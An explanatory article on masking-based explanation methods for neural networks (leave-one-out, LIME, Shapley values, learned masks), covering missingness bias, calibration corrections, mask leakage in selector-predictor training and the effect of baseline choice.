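# Limitations of masking-based explanations for neural networks, and which of them interaction-based explanations address

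## How does a masking-based explanation work?

Masking is a way to find which parts of an input drive a trained neural network's output. A researcher hides part of the input, runs the network again and compares the two outputs. If hiding one word of a film review changes the output from a confident "positive" to a "negative", the word counts as important to that prediction, and if the output hardly changes, it counts as unimportant. The unit the researcher hides is called a feature, which may be a word, a pixel, a region of an image or a position in a DNA sequence, depending on the network.

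People use outside tests such as masking because nobody can trace an output by hand through a network's weights. Alternatives include computing gradients (how fast the output changes under tiny changes to the input) and building models simple enough to read directly, but masking is very common. In *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found 26 existing methods that rely on it, including several of the most widely used. The longer journal version, *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), links the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike except in one circumstance and attributes any difference in the result to that circumstance.

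### The masked input

Let f be the network, x an input with d features, and f(x) a single number, say the probability of one class. A mask z is a list of d ones and zeros, where 1 means "keep this feature" and 0 means "hide it". Most networks need a complete input, so something has to fill the hidden places. That filler is the baseline b. The masked input is then

x′ = x·z + b·(1 − z)

with the multiplication done feature by feature. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, write the operation in this form and give zero and the dataset mean as common choices of b. For text, b may be a padding token or a row of zeros in place of the numbers that encode the word.

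Take a two-word review, "not bad", and a network whose output is the probability that a review is positive. Suppose that it gives these four outputs (the numbers are made up):

| Words kept | Mask z | Output |
|---|---|---|
| not, bad | (1, 1) | 0.80 |
| not | (1, 0) | 0.40 |
| bad | (0, 1) | 0.10 |
| neither | (0, 0) | 0.50 |

For a given baseline, this table contains everything that masking can show about how the network treats the review. With d features, the table has 2^d rows, which is four for two words and about a billion for a thirty-word review, so nobody computes all the rows for a review that long. The methods below differ mostly in which rows they compute and how they summarize them.

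### Three choices

According to Covert and colleagues, three choices define every masking-based method: how to remove features, which model output to observe, and how to summarise the results.

The simplest way to remove a feature is to replace it with a fixed baseline. Other methods blur the feature, replace it with the output of a generative model, or average the network's output over many replacement values from a background distribution, such as the feature's values in the training data. A few train a separate network for each set of features.

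A masking-based explanation usually measures changes in the probability of one class, or in a simple function of it such as the log-odds. It can also measure changes in the network's error against the true label. A high score then means that the feature reduced the error, not necessarily that it raised the class's probability. Averaging the error over a dataset gives an explanation of the network's general behaviour, whereas the methods described here explain one prediction at a time.

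Masking-based methods differ most visibly in the summary they produce. Some give each feature an attribution score, which measures how much the feature contributed to the prediction. Others select a set of important features.

These choices combine freely. *Explaining by Removing* builds and compares more than 60 new methods by recombining existing options. But a fault in the removal step carries over into the summary, even if the method of summarizing is well-founded.

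Below, v(S) is the output being explained when the features in S are kept and the others are replaced with baseline values, and D is the set of all features.

### Leaving one feature out

The oldest and cheapest summary hides one feature and keeps all the others. The leave-one-out score of feature i is

v(D) − v(D without i)

The score is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 for "not" and 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 for "bad", so both words appear to push the review towards "positive". The scores are not shares of the prediction, because they sum to 1.10 while the outputs for the full and empty reviews differ by only 0.30.

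We can just as easily run the test in reverse, adding each word to the empty review. "Not" then scores 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 and "bad" scores 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40. Both signs have flipped, though the network and review are the same. Both calculations are correct, but they disagree because the effect of each word depends on whether the other is present.

For images, this procedure is called occlusion. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered different portions of an image with a grey square and recorded the classifier's output each time, to test whether the network located the object or relied on the surrounding scene. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied the test to language, erasing words, phrases, single dimensions of word vectors, and hidden units inside the network. It also used negative scores, which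 occur when erasing something improves the network's decision, as a sign that the network was probably giving weight to the wrong thing. The method is still used in biology. In *NPBIP*, a system that predicts which nucleic-acid sequences a protein binds, the developers masked windows of three nucleotides and measured the change in predicted binding strength.

Leave-one-out needs only one run of the network per feature, plus one for the full input, but it does not use the rows of the table in which two or more features are missing.

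### LIME: a straight line through random masks

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) draws on more of the table. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set it out for any classifier, neural or not:

1. Divide the input into units that a person can recognise: words for text, and for images "super-pixels", which are contiguous patches of similar pixels.
2. Draw many random masks over these units, build the masked copies and record the classifier's output on each.
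3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, so that lightly masked copies count for more.
4. Fit a linear model, g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d, that predicts the recorded outputs from the masks.
5. Allow only a small number K of non-zero coefficients, so that the explanation stays short. The coefficients are the attribution scores.

An example from the LIME paper shows how an explanation can reveal a problem that accuracy does not. A classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one post listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class.

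On "not bad", with all four rows weighted equally, the best linear fit is 0.30 + 0.30 for "not" + 0.00 for "bad". The fit is poor, with an error of 0.20 on every row. For the full review, it predicts 0.60 where the network gives 0.80. The scores also depend on the weighting. If the full review counts four times as much as the empty one, and each single word counts twice as much as the empty one, "not" rises to 0.43 and "bad" to 0.13. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that where a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring the fit on the masked copies and showing it to the user.

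Karakaya and Ercetin treat the question of how many masks are enough as a problem of communication over a noisy channel. If k of d features matter, the number of bits needed to identify them is log₂ of the number of ways to choose k from d, or about 33 bits for 10 super-pixels out of 50. Each run of the network supplies a limited amount of information, and they prove that no fitting procedure can reliably recover the right set when the runs supply too little in total. Cutting an image into finer super-pixels increases the information needed. They model the network's departures from a straight line as random noise, which is a simplification, because in the two-word table those departures are perfectly repeatable and come from the way the words combine.

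### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

The two directions of the leave-one-out test gave "not" a score of 0.70 and a score of −0.10. The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, settles the matter by averaging. Start from the baseline, add the features one at a time in some order, and note how much the output changes when feature i arrives. The average of that change over all possible orders is the Shapley value of i. Grouping together the orders in which the same set S comes before i gives the usual formula:

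φᵢ = Σ over all S not containing i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and the factor with the factorials is the fraction of orderings of the features in which the features in S, and no others, come before i.

Two words can be added in two orders. "Not" changes the output by −0.10 when it comes first and by +0.70 when it comes second, so its Shapley value, the average, is 0.30. "Bad" changes it by −0.40 when it comes first and by +0.40 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is zero. The zero is correct, but someone who saw only the scores would think "bad" was irrelevant, even though deleting it halves the network's output, from 0.80 to 0.40.

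Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the main argument for accepting this average over any other. They considered every explanation that takes the form of a sum of per-feature scores and imposed three conditions:

- The scores and the baseline output must add up to the network's actual output (here 0.50 + 0.30 + 0 = 0.80).
- A feature that is absent from the input must score zero.
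- If the network changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever else is present, its score must not fall.

The Shapley values are the only summary of the table that meets all three. However, the theorem takes the masking procedure as given, so it does not show that the numbers in the table are worth summarising.

Exact computation needs all 2^d rows. KernelSHAP, from the same paper, gets around this by turning the problem into a LIME-style linear fit with a particular weighting. A mask that keeps s of d features receives the weight

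(d − 1) / [ C(d, s) · s · (d − s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from d. The weight is infinite for the full and the empty mask, which forces the fit to pass through those two rows exactly. Among the rest, nearly full and nearly empty masks dominate: with ten features, a mask that keeps one of them weighs 70 times as much as a mask that keeps five. For "not bad" the fit must start at 0.50 and end at 0.80, the two single-word rows weigh the same, and the solution is 0.30 and 0 again. (The equal-weight fit in the LIME example gave the same pair only because there are two words; with more features the two generally part ways.) In practice KernelSHAP fits the line to a sample of masks, so its scores are estimates.

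### Searching for the best mask

Besides scores, the other way to summarise the table is to look for a single informative mask. An inclusion mask keeps the smallest set of features that preserves the prediction, and an occlusion mask hides the smallest set whose loss destroys it. Fong and Vedaldi, in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017), called the searches for these masks the preservation game and the deletion game. An occlusion mask is found by searching, whereas Zeiler and Fergus moved their grey square over every part of the image in turn.

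The two masks can select different words in the same input. In this example, an output above 0.5 counts as positive. The output for "not bad" falls to 0.40 with "not" alone and 0.10 with "bad" alone, so the inclusion mask has to keep both words for the output to stay positive. The occlusion mask hides only one word, because hiding either is enough to make the output no longer positive. "Not" is the better candidate because hiding it lowers the output more.

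For an inclusion mask, Fong and Vedaldi minimise

λ·(size of z) − f(x′)

where "size" means the amount of the input that the mask keeps and λ sets the price of keeping it. The search is hard in a precise sense. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, proved that finding the smallest sufficient set for a network with standard ReLU units and a fixed baseline is NP-complete, which means that no efficient general algorithm is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Even a good approximation of its size is out of reach in the worst case. The practical way out is to let the entries of z take any value between 0 and 1 and improve them step by step along the gradient. Unlike LIME and KernelSHAP, such a method needs the gradient of the network as well as its outputs.

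With this much freedom, the search can find masks that exploit quirks of the network and don't match anything a person would recognise. Fong and Vedaldi therefore penalised ragged masks, optimised a coarse mask that they then enlarged, and shifted the image at random during the search. λ is also hard to choose, because it weighs the mask's size against the network's output and there is no natural way to compare the two. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) removes λ by fixing the mask's area in advance and finding the mask of that area that gives the highest output. It then reports the smallest area whose best mask reaches a set output level.

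### Networks that output masks

Optimising a mask usually takes hundreds of iterations and must be repeated for each image. Dabkowski and Gal, in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017), instead trained a second network to produce the masks. It learns from many images to output masks that manipulate the classifier's scores, then produces a mask for a new image in a single pass. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) uses a common formula to describe both these networks and per-image optimisation. It withholds the true label from the mask network because users often want explanations where no label is available. Linder, Chen and colleagues (2020) applied the approach to biological sequences with Scrambler networks, which learn the smallest set of features to preserve so that another network's prediction is maintained,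 or to perturb so that it is disrupted.

This faster approach adds a source of error, because the mask is itself a prediction and can be wrong. Covert and colleagues describe a subtler problem with two methods, L2X and INVASE, which train the mask network together with another network that makes predictions from the kept features. The two networks can learn a code in which the choice of positions reveals the answer, regardless of what those positions contain. A later method, REAL-X, avoids this by first training the predicting network on random masks.

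Bassan and colleagues train the classifier itself to output a small sufficient set alongside each prediction. Their training penalises wrong predictions, sets that fail to preserve the prediction, and large sets. Because the network has to be trained this way, the method cannot explain one that is already in use.

### Three weaknesses

A masked input may be unlike anything in the training data, and Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) warn in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* that a network may behave erratically on such inputs. Filling the masked positions with a different baseline can also change the explanation. A single feature's score combines its own effect with its interactions with other features. An interaction is the difference between the joint effect of several features and the sum of their separate effects. For example, adding "not" and "bad" separately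 to the empty review produces effects that sum to −0.50, but adding them together raises the output by 0.30.

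## What goes wrong when masked inputs are unlike the training data?

In the two-word table, hiding "bad" cuts the output from 0.80 to 0.40. The network loses any evidence that "bad" carried, but it also receives an input unlike any review in the training data, such as "not" followed by a row of zeros. Part of the drop may be a reaction to that unfamiliar input. The output is a single number, so we can't tell from it how much each effect contributes.

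An input unlike a network's training data is out-of-distribution. The network's output for such an input may be unreliable because training never corrected it. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept that this is a problem but object to the usual way of stating it, which they credit to Sara Hooker and colleagues. They argue that, for one trained network, replacing the features is unambiguously what changed the output. Asking what would have happened if the masked input had been familiar means asking about a different network, trained on different data.

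Their own objection is that people expect a score to reflect what the network learned from its data, but on inputs that never occurred in training, the output depends heavily on factors such as the random starting weights. Suppose someone trains a network to judge the sentiment of single words from a dictionary, then explains its judgements by replacing each word with a special mask token. Every explanation compares the network's output for the word with its output for the mask token alone. The training data contained no examples of the mask token, so retraining the network from a different random seed could change all the scores.

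As Hase and colleagues point out, a single output can't show whether the network is responding to the missing information or to the fill that replaced it. Comparing outputs can. Suppose one copy of a photograph has a patch blacked out and another has the same patch greyed out. Both have lost the same information, so if the network classifies them differently, the fill is responsible. Several of the experiments below rely on this kind of comparison.

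### Measuring the bias

Missingness bias is a systematic shift in a network's predictions that comes from the way someone masks the features and not from the information lost. The name is due to Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. To measure it, run the network on clean inputs and record the share p_k that it assigns to each class k. Then hide each feature at random with some fixed probability, run the network again and record the new shares q_k. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, define the bias as

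Σ over all classes k of [ q_k · log(q_k / p_k) ]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of proportions differs from another, which is zero when the two match. If a network calls half of clean brain scans "tumour" and half "healthy", but calls 90% of the masked scans "healthy", the bias is 0.1·log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9·log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

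The formula uses only the total number of predictions for each class, so it misses errors that cancel out. If masking changed as many predictions from "tumour" to "healthy" as from "healthy" to "tumour", the measured bias would be zero, however many predictions had changed. The formula can also give a high bias for a network that is predicting sensibly. If every pixel is hidden and 60% of scans are healthy, the best guess is "healthy" every time, but this gives a bias of 0.51. The measure is therefore most informative when the evidence for the right answer is still visible.

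Sridhar and colleagues tested a brain-scan classifier that correctly found a tumour in a full scan, and found it again when they hid part of the tumour region. When they hid irrelevant parts of the scan instead, the classifier changed its prediction to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Across scans, masking shifted predictions towards "healthy" even when they avoided masking the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be. They also warn that someone could exploit the difference between natural and masked inputs to build a model that hides its use of race or gender from an explanation method.

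### Image classifiers that classify the mask

Jain and colleagues tested two classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first, ResNet-50, is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. It needs a value for every pixel, so they hid parts of the image by blacking out squares of 16 by 16 pixels. The second, ViT-S, is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes each as a separate unit called a token. They could hide patches from this network by dropping their tokens without replacing them.

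Blacking out more patches at random made ResNet-50 increasingly predict a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Scattered black squares somewhat resemble a crossword, so the network seems to have classified the mask. Depending on which patches were missing, it labelled one photograph of a flatworm a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, whereas ViT-S labelled it a flatworm or a sea slug.

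Lost information doesn't explain this well, because ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues masked the least relevant patches first. They also measured how close in meaning each new prediction was to the original one. With a quarter of the image hidden, ResNet-50's new predictions were largely unrelated to the picture, while ViT-S's stayed related.

This comparison changes both the network and the masking method, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from dropping tokens. Vision transformers also cope well with black patches. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) cites earlier work in which vision transformers retained an accuracy of up to 60% on ImageNet with 80% of the image blacked out at random.

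Balasubramanian and Feizi's results on ResNet-50 alone are cleaner evidence. They hid 16-by-16 patches in different orders and averaged the accuracy over all levels of masking. The average was 0.34 when they blacked out the most important patches first, but only 0.18 when they blacked out patches at random. Removing the most important patches first should lower accuracy more, but it lowered accuracy less because those patches tend to lie together and leave one large hole, while random patches leave black squares scattered across the image.

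This bias also affects explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the same images with eight different fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the rankings agreed little more than random ones would. For ViT-S, they agreed perfectly, but only because patches were masked by dropping their tokens, so the fill colour had no effect.

Jain and colleagues also tested whether LIME's rankings reflected the network being explained. They removed the top-ranked patches and counted how often the prediction changed. They tried four rankings on each network: LIME's ranking for that network, one for an identical network trained from another random seed, one for the other architecture, and a random one. On ResNet-50, all four changed the prediction about equally often. On ViT-S with dropped tokens, the network's own ranking changed the prediction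 most often, and the random one had little effect.

### The same problem in text

Words are easier to remove than pixels, and it's tempting to assume that language models escape the problem. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of hiding a word:

- Replace it with the mask token.
- Set the numbers that encode it to zero.
- Cut it out, so that the text becomes shorter.
- Instruct the network's attention layers to ignore its position.
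- Average the predictions over words that a language model suggests for the gap.

One study trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used language models, on each of two tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) and judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2). It then hid 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random. Every method hid the same words, so differences in accuracy reflect how they were hidden.

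The mask token and the attention instruction did best. On film reviews, zeros did up to 10.45 percentage points worse than the mask token for BERT, and cutting words out did up to 4.72 points worse than the attention instruction for RoBERTa. The mask token may work well for BERT because it appears constantly in BERT's initial training. Explanation methods for text often use zeros, and these results suggest that some of their scores reflect the model's response to the zeros.

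### Filling the gap with something plausible

One remedy is to use a generative model to fill in a masked image patch or missing word, so that the input looks more like the training data.

The better a generative model is at filling in masked inputs realistically, the more likely it is to put back what the researcher took out. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a masked dog's snout. The generative model may draw a new snout, since that is what most likely belongs in the middle of a dog's face. The classifier's output then hardly changes, so the explanation rates the snout as unimportant even if the classifier depends on it. Similarly, if "bad" is masked in "not bad at all", a language model may well fill in "bad" again. Averaging over many replacements weakens this effect but does not remove it.

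A plausible replacement doesn't guarantee a reliable output either. In Hase and colleagues' comparison, averaging over words suggested by a second model was regularly more than 10 points less accurate than the best method. One possible reason is that a plausible word adds new evidence. If the second model fills the gap in "not … at all" with "good", it reverses the review's meaning. The method also takes more compute, because it needs the second model and many runs of the network for each mask. Researchers also disagree about whether a replacement should depend on the features still visible, a dispute discussed in the next section.

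### Training the network on masked inputs

The opposite approach is to keep the masked inputs as they are and train the network on them. Jain and colleagues retrained their classifiers on images with half the patches removed at random. After retraining, ResNet-50's predictions stayed unchanged under masking far more often, while ViT-S with dropped tokens behaved much as before.

Hase and colleagues did the same for text and called it Counterfactual Training. For every text in a training batch, they added a copy with the same label but only 5% to 50% of the words. Accuracy on masked text rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the ways of hiding words almost disappeared. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

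Counterfactual Training changed the explanations more than that small loss suggests. Hase and colleagues searched at random for inclusion masks, here small sets of words that would preserve a prediction. On the sentence-pair task, ordinary networks were on average 1.5 points more confident when given only the chosen words than when given the whole text. After Counterfactual Training, networks were 15.4 points less confident on the best sets the search found than on the whole text. It is easy to find an odd fragment that pushes an ordinary network's confidence to an extreme, so an inclusion mask that appears to capture the evidence may succeed because the remaining text is odd.

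Balasubramanian and Feizi object that a retrained network is only a stand-in for the original. If a hospital wants to know why its classifier flagged a scan, explaining a different classifier won't answer the question. Hase and colleagues avoid this problem by training on masked texts from the start and using the resulting network for the task itself. This is a good solution for people who train the network themselves and plan for explanations in advance, but it doesn't help those who have only a finished network or access to one through a company's servers.

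### Building a network that can leave a gap

Dropping tokens, and telling attention layers to ignore a position, take advantage of the way transformers already work. Convolutional networks have no equivalent, and Balasubramanian and Feizi designed one, which they call layer masking. It requires no retraining and works as follows:

1. Pass the mask through the network alongside the image.
2. Before each filter is applied, discard the hidden values and fill a narrow strip along the edge of the hole with averages of the neighbouring visible values.
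3. After each filter, update the mask so that it keeps every position to which at least one visible value contributed.
4. Where the network averages over the whole image near the end, average over the visible part only.

Step 2 uses the strip because filters respond to sharp edges. If the hole contained zeros, its outline would activate the edge-detecting filters, and the network would again react to the mask.

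Under layer masking, ResNet-50 kept more than 70% accuracy with half the patches of each image hidden at random. As expected, accuracy averaged over all levels of masking was lower when the most important patches were removed first (0.48) than when patches were removed at random (0.58).

Balasubramanian and Feizi then ran LIME on 512 images with each way of masking. These are the results for 16-by-16 patches:

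| Masking used by LIME | Accuracy after removing the 20 top patches (lower is better) | Alignment of scores with the object (higher is better) | Overlap of top 20 patches with the object (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black fill | 0.701 | 0.020 | 0.087 |
| Grey fill | 0.609 | 0.078 | 0.113 |
| Layer masking | 0.334 | 0.250 | 0.186 |

Layer masking also came first on all three measures when the images were divided into irregular segments, though by smaller margins. The accuracy test greys out patches, which if anything should favour LIME with grey fill, so the result in the first column is fairly strong. The measures in the other two columns assume that the network relies on the object. If it had learned to recognise a boat by the water, a faithful explanation would score badly on both.

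This approach involves rewriting the network layer by layer, which requires full access to the model and a different design for each architecture. Built-in support for missing data does not guarantee less missingness bias either. Sridhar and colleagues tested XGBoost, a decision-tree method that accepts inputs with missing values, and found that using this support could make the bias worse on two medical datasets.

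### Correcting the outputs afterwards

Sridhar and colleagues propose a much cheaper repair, MCal, which leaves the network untouched. A classifier produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, before it converts the scores to probabilities. MCal takes the list of logits z for a masked input and replaces it with

Wz + b

where W is a table of numbers and b a list of them. To find W and b, it compares the network's outputs on clean and masked versions of the same inputs, and adjusts the numbers until the corrected output for the masked version best predicts the class that the network chose for the clean one. The fitting problem is convex, meaning that it has no false optima in which the search could get stuck. Since the bias varies with the amount of masking, Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each level.

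The paper tested MCal on eight medical datasets of images, exam questions and patient records, with a vision transformer, a Llama language model and XGBoost. MCal often reduced missingness bias more than retraining or changing the architecture did, though not in every case, and it did not reduce the classifiers' accuracy. The paper concludes that missingness bias is often a superficial feature of the outputs, and that researchers had been wrong to assume that fixing it required retraining or a new architecture.

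There are reasons to be careful with this conclusion. MCal sees only the final logits, so it can recover a correct answer only if the logits still contain some trace of it. When black squares lead a network to see a crossword, there may be no trace of a flatworm left to recover. None of the eight datasets poses the thousand-way choice on which Jain and colleagues saw the crosswords, and with that many classes W has a million entries, which makes overfitting likely. (Sridhar and colleagues suggest a simpler W for such cases.)

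The evidence that MCal improves explanations is also weaker than it looks. On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP scored better with MCal on a test of whether the top-ranked features alone preserve the network's confidence. But MCal is trained to push predictions for masked inputs towards the prediction for the full input, so it would tend to improve scores on this test for any ranking, including a bad one.

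*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) examines confidence instead of class frequencies. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are correct. Masking can destroy this match, and explanation methods that measure importance by changes in probability then rely on probabilities that don't reflect how often the network is right.

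Decker and colleagues make the connection exact for the question of how much a set of features S helps a network across a whole dataset. Let the help be the fall in average error (measured by cross-entropy, the usual training error for classifiers) when the network sees S instead of a fully masked input. They prove that

help from S = bias of the fully masked output + information about the label in the output for S − calibration error for S

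The researcher wants to know only the middle term. The other two would be zero if the network were perfectly calibrated under every mask.

The bound for a single prediction is much looser. With probability 1 − δ, the mean squared difference between the actual scores and those from a perfectly calibrated network is at most twice the largest calibration error plus √(8·log(1/δ)). At 95% confidence the last term alone is about 4.9, but Shapley scores for a class probability lie between −1 and 1, so the mean squared difference can never exceed 4. The bound therefore guarantees nothing at that level, so the case for calibrating single explanations has to rest on experiments.

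ReCalX corrects calibration under masking by extending temperature scaling, a standard method that divides all the logits by one number T. A T above 1 makes the network less confident. ReCalX sorts masks into bins by the share of features hidden and fits a separate T for each bin. On ImageNet, with hidden features replaced by zeros, the largest calibration error of ResNet-50 at any level of masking was 0.418. Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, reduced it to 0.181, and ReCalX reduced it to 0.013. For a vision transformer, ordinary temperature scaling raised the error from 0.262 to 0.306, while ReCalX lowered it to 0.008. A network that is well calibrated on clean data can therefore still be badly calibrated under masking.

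Explanations also improved, though by less. Decker and colleagues measured how much LIME's scores changed after tiny changes to the image. For the vision transformer with zero fill, ReCalX reduced the average change from 1.50 to 1.16. They also retrained a network on an electricity dataset without the three top-ranked features, a test in which a larger increase in error indicates a better ranking. The error rose by 33% with ReCalX's ranking and by 24% with the original one.

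ReCalX never changes the order of the classes, which preserves the behaviour under study but limits what the method can correct. If the network classifies a masked image of a flatworm as a crossword, it still does so after ReCalX, only with less confidence. No choice of T can change missingness bias as Sridhar and colleagues measure it, since their formula uses only the top class. MCal can reorder the classes, but the explanation then describes a network that sometimes gives different answers from the original. Both methods need the logits, which companies that offer models over the internet may not disclose, and ReCalX also needs a few hundred correctly labelled examples.

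### When the mask gives away the answer

Even a neutral fill can leave information in the outline of the hole. If a researcher cuts a pair of sunglasses out of a photograph along its edge, the hole is still shaped like sunglasses. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested whether ResNet-50 uses such shapes. They first hid each object with a mask that followed its outline, then cut the mask into four quarters and swapped them across the image. The rearranged mask covers the same area but no longer shows the object's shape, and it usually exposes part of the object, so accuracy should be clearly higher than with the original mask if the model ignores mask shape. With black or grey fill, the gap was narrower than with layer masking, and for some classes, such as T-shirts, accuracy could even be higher when the object was fully hidden.

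The fill colour can also mislead the network. When the masked area was black, the network often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse. Training on images with grey patches made ResNet-50 much more robust overall, but it still appeared to recognise sunglasses from the shape of the masked area.

In these tests the leak is an accident, but training can reward it in L2X and INVASE, where the network that chooses the mask (the selector) trains together with the one that predicts from the kept features (the predictor). INVASE's training goal is to predict well while keeping few features. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) illustrates the problem with a shop that sells ice cream only on days of 25°C or more. Temperature alone determines whether the shop sells ice cream, so a correct explanation would name it every day. But the selector can hide the temperature on all warm days,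 replacing it with a zero, and the predictor can learn that a zero means "warm". The predictions stay perfect and the selector keeps fewer features, so this solution scores better than the correct one. The resulting explanation marks temperature as irrelevant on warm days.

Ellinson and colleagues prove that such a solution exists whenever the answer depends only on which range a feature falls into. The selector can then hide the feature at least as often as the feature falls into its most common range. They tested this on artificial data with 11 features, where the sign of the eleventh determined which of the others mattered. Positive and negative values were equally common, so a selector could wrongly hide the eleventh feature half the time without losing accuracy. INVASE identified it as important in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%.

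A more extreme version, which Ellinson and colleagues credit to Jethani and colleagues (2021), needs no such feature. With handwritten digits, the selector could keep one particular pixel for every "0", a different one for every "1", and so on. The predictor could then identify the digit from the pixel's position without using its value, and the explanation would score very well on accuracy and brevity.

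REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' remedy, trains its predictor first, on random masks. These masks contain no code for the predictor to learn, and the selector cannot introduce one because it is trained afterwards. In Ellinson and colleagues' test, REAL-X identified the eleventh feature every time.

They object that the predictor now has to make predictions from every possible set of kept features, and the number of sets doubles with each feature added. If it does poorly on some of them, it will mislead the selector. On one of the artificial tasks, REAL-X found 82% of the relevant features, while their own method, Hide&Seek, found 99%. On another, 15% of the features REAL-X picked were irrelevant, compared with 4% for Hide&Seek. The separate stages also complicate training. REAL-X took 76 seconds and Hide&Seek took 5, although INVASE took well over an hour.

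Hide&Seek goes back to training the selector and predictor together, but without a fixed fill. It mixes each feature with a random value drawn from that feature's own distribution, and the selector sets the proportion. A hidden temperature, for example, looks like an ordinary temperature, so there is no zero for the predictor to interpret. (Scrambler networks also use random replacements, for biological sequences.) On the artificial tasks, Hide&Seek typically identified the eleventh feature in every case, and in more than 99% of cases when the features were strongly correlated.

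Hide&Seek's results on real features are more mixed. Ellinson and colleagues generated labels for highly correlated credit-card data using known rules, so they knew which features mattered. Hide&Seek did best overall on the three tasks where one feature determined which rule applied. But on one of the simpler tasks, it found only 67% of the relevant features, and 26% of the features it selected were irrelevant, while INVASE made no mistakes.

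Ellinson and colleagues also claim that leaks become impossible in an ideal version, where the selector keeps or hides each feature entirely and the replacements for hidden features are drawn to fit the visible ones. Their argument treats the set of kept features as fixed, but the selector chooses it after looking at the input. Suppose the input includes a row of irrelevant coin flips. The selector could keep the heads when the answer is "yes" and the tails when it is "no". Even after each hidden flip is replaced with a new fair one, a surplus of heads would indicate "yes". The penalty on kept features discourages this strategy, and training may never find it, but random replacement does not rule it out.

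## How much does the explanation depend on what replaces a masked feature?

Even if every masked input were realistic and the network's output on it reliable, the choice of baseline would still affect the explanation, because a masking score compares a feature's actual value with the value that replaces it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out that it makes no sense to ask how far a feature is responsible for an output without specifying what the input should have been instead.

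A linear model shows how much can turn on this. If the output is a constant plus β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, replacing feature i with its baseline value bᵢ changes the output by the same amount whatever the other features are. The leave-one-out score and the Shapley value are then both

βᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ)

Take a made-up model that predicts a flat's monthly rent in euros as 10 times its area in square metres plus 40 times its floor number. It predicts €800 for a 60 m² flat on the fifth floor. Here are the scores against two baselines:

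| Baseline | Predicted rent of the baseline | Score of area | Score of floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average flat: 55 m², second floor | 630 | 50 | 120 |
| The tenant's old flat: 30 m², third floor | 420 | 300 | 80 |

Flats of all these sizes exist on all these floors, so no input here is out-of-distribution. Yet floor matters more in the first row and area matters more in the second. Both rows are correct, because the first explains why the flat costs more than average and the second why it costs more than the tenant's old flat.

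When features interact, the baseline of one feature also affects the scores of the others. If the output is x₁ times x₂ and the baselines are b₁ and b₂, the Shapley value of x₁ is (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ + b₂)/2, which depends on both baselines.

### Features that equal their baseline

If a feature already has its baseline value, masking it leaves the input unchanged, so its leave-one-out score and Shapley value are zero. In the rent example, if the baseline is the average flat, the area of a 55 m² flat scores zero because the average flat is also 55 m², although area accounts for €550 of the predicted rent.

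Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, examined this problem in image classifiers using integrated gradients. This method adds up the network's gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the input and multiplies each feature's total by xᵢ − bᵢ. It doesn't hide sets of features as the masking methods do, but it needs a baseline for the same reason. With a black baseline, it gave no importance to the black parts of a killer whale. With a baseline of another colour, it gives no importance to pixels of that colour instead.

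Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is recorded as zero and the baseline is also zero, blood sugar gets a score of zero, although such a level would be fatal. They accept that a missing feature should score zero, since that is the purpose of a baseline, but here zero also represents a dangerously low blood sugar level.

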